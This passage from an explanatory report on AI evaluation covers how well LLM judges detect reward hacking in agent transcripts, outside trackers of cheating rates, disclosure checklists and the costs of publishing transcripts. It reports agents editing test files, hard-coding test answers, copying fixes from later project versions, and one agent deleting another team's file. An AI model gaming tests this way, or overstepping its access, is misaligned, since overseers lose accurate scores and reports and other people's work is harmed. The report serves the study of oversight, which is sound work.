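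F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a transcript has one hacking command and the model lists it along with one innocent command, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%. If the model lists only innocent commands, F1 is zero.

| Model | F1 (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 72.6 | 69.7 |
| Muse Wonder | 61.5 | 65.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.0 | 68.6 | 54.8 |
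| Kimi K3 | 52.7 | 54.1 | 56.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.5 | 54.6 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.9 | 57.9 | 55.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.3 | 33.0 | 37.4 |

(The researchers calculated F1 for each transcript before averaging, so the F1 column doesn't follow from the other two.)

Even the best model missed more than a quarter of the hacking commands in an average transcript. But a reviewer often needs only to notice that a run contains a hack, which is easier than pinpointing the commands. Every HackBench transcript contains a hack, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms on runs without hacks.

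Most of the hacks are also artificial. Agents committed the hacks themselves in only 41 transcripts. For the other 128, GLM-5.2 inserted hacking commands into real transcripts and adjusted the later output to match. GLM-5.2 then ranked last at detecting hacks, which suggests that inserting a convincing hack is easier than finding one. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked the insertions, and people reviewed only the cases where the two disagreed, so any errors that both models made remain in the answer key. GPT-5.6 Sol did the first screening for natural hacks, and the ones it missed never entered the benchmark, which may inflate its score.

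LLM judges do better on simpler material. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that made it easy to write the test answers into their code or edit the test files. An LLM judge was highly effective at detecting this cheating in unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection little.

For now, a model is best used to decide which transcripts people should read first. People should also read a random sample of those it didn't flag. Suppose the model flags 40 of 1,000 transcripts, and people confirm that 30 of them are hacks. They then read a random 100 of the other 960 and find two more. The model has probably missed about 19 hacks, so the best estimate of the hack rate is 4.9%, not the 3% found from the flagged transcripts alone. But a sample of 100 is small, and the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 68.

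### An outside tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, publishes reward-hacking rates that don't depend on developers' reports. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

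The large differences between models are informative, but the small ones probably aren't. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs, and a single case of cheating would give a rate of 0.8%. The 1.1% figure doesn't fit that total, so some scenarios must have had more runs. Even so, a few incidents could reorder the models at the top.

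The tracker also uses a broad definition of cheating. In one example, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was using. This is bad behaviour, but a model could do it often without inflating its benchmark scores. The tracker's cheating rates therefore can't be used to correct a score in someone else's paper. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which also limits how far outsiders can check its verdicts.

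### Who can require disclosure

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects submissions that lack its checklist, which includes questions about error bars, code and instructions to human participants. However, answering "no" to a question isn't in itself a reason for rejection.

Some evidence suggests that checklists change what authors report. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, studied 10,405 checklist responses from language-technology conferences. After the conferences introduced the checklist, more papers reported details such as hyperparameters, validation results and summary statistics. Still, authors said they would release code for only 46% of submissions. Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, found that about three quarters of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019 came with code, up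 from less than half a year earlier. The checklist alone doesn't explain this increase, because the conference also introduced a policy encouraging code release that year and sharing was already becoming more common.

Answering a checklist question also doesn't guarantee a usable report. Language-technology conferences now ask authors about their human annotators, yet the typical human evaluation that Mei and colleagues read still left out most of the details needed to repeat it. Reviewers could verify a required link to the outputs more easily than an answer to another question, because they can open the link.

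Leaderboards can impose a stronger sanction because they can withhold the score. But their rules bind only the teams that submit, and a company can still announce its own score in a blog post. Benchmark designers can reduce the need for enforcement by avoiding known flaws, and BenchJack (Wang et al.) gives them a checklist based on eight flaws that recurred in past incidents.

Governments have so far offered more advice than rules on this point. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, an international group of public AI evaluation bodies, asks evaluators to report how extensively people audited the automatic measures and what qualitative checks supported them. It also asks them to report confidence intervals and disclose conflicts of interest. The guidance carries no penalties and warns that overly rigid reporting standards could themselves encourage gaming.

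### Cost, privacy, secrecy and leaked answers

Publishing transcripts is easy, but reading them takes a long time. At a million characters each, 2,000 transcripts take up only about 2 gigabytes, yet a person who reads 1,500 characters a minute would need almost 12 hours for the median transcript in HackBench. No reviewer will read all of a paper's transcripts, which is another reason for authors to state which ones they read and to let outsiders sample the rest.

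Privacy is a serious objection to publishing this material when the prompts come from real users or the judges can be identified, but it hardly applies to a model's answers on a public benchmark. A team that tests on private conversations can publish its results on public prompts in full and give only totals for the private ones.

Companies also worry that rivals could train on their models' detailed reasoning. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning of its o1 model in 2024. But many exploits are visible without the reasoning. For example, an agent's commands and their output are enough to show that it opened a later version of the project and copied the fix. Where even those are sensitive, the AAIMES guidance suggests giving trusted bodies more detail than the public.

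The hardest problem with publishing transcripts is that they can leak answers. A transcript of a successful attempt usually contains a solution, so if evaluators publish one for every pass, later agents can find the solutions online and later models can memorize them. The network therefore recommends holding back part of a test set, possibly a large part, because developers can generate new training data from whatever is public. Evaluators could release full transcripts for the public part and let an independent auditor read the rest. When the maintainers retire a task, they can publish its remaining transcripts. The scores may be outdated by then, but researchers could still check which ones were genuine.
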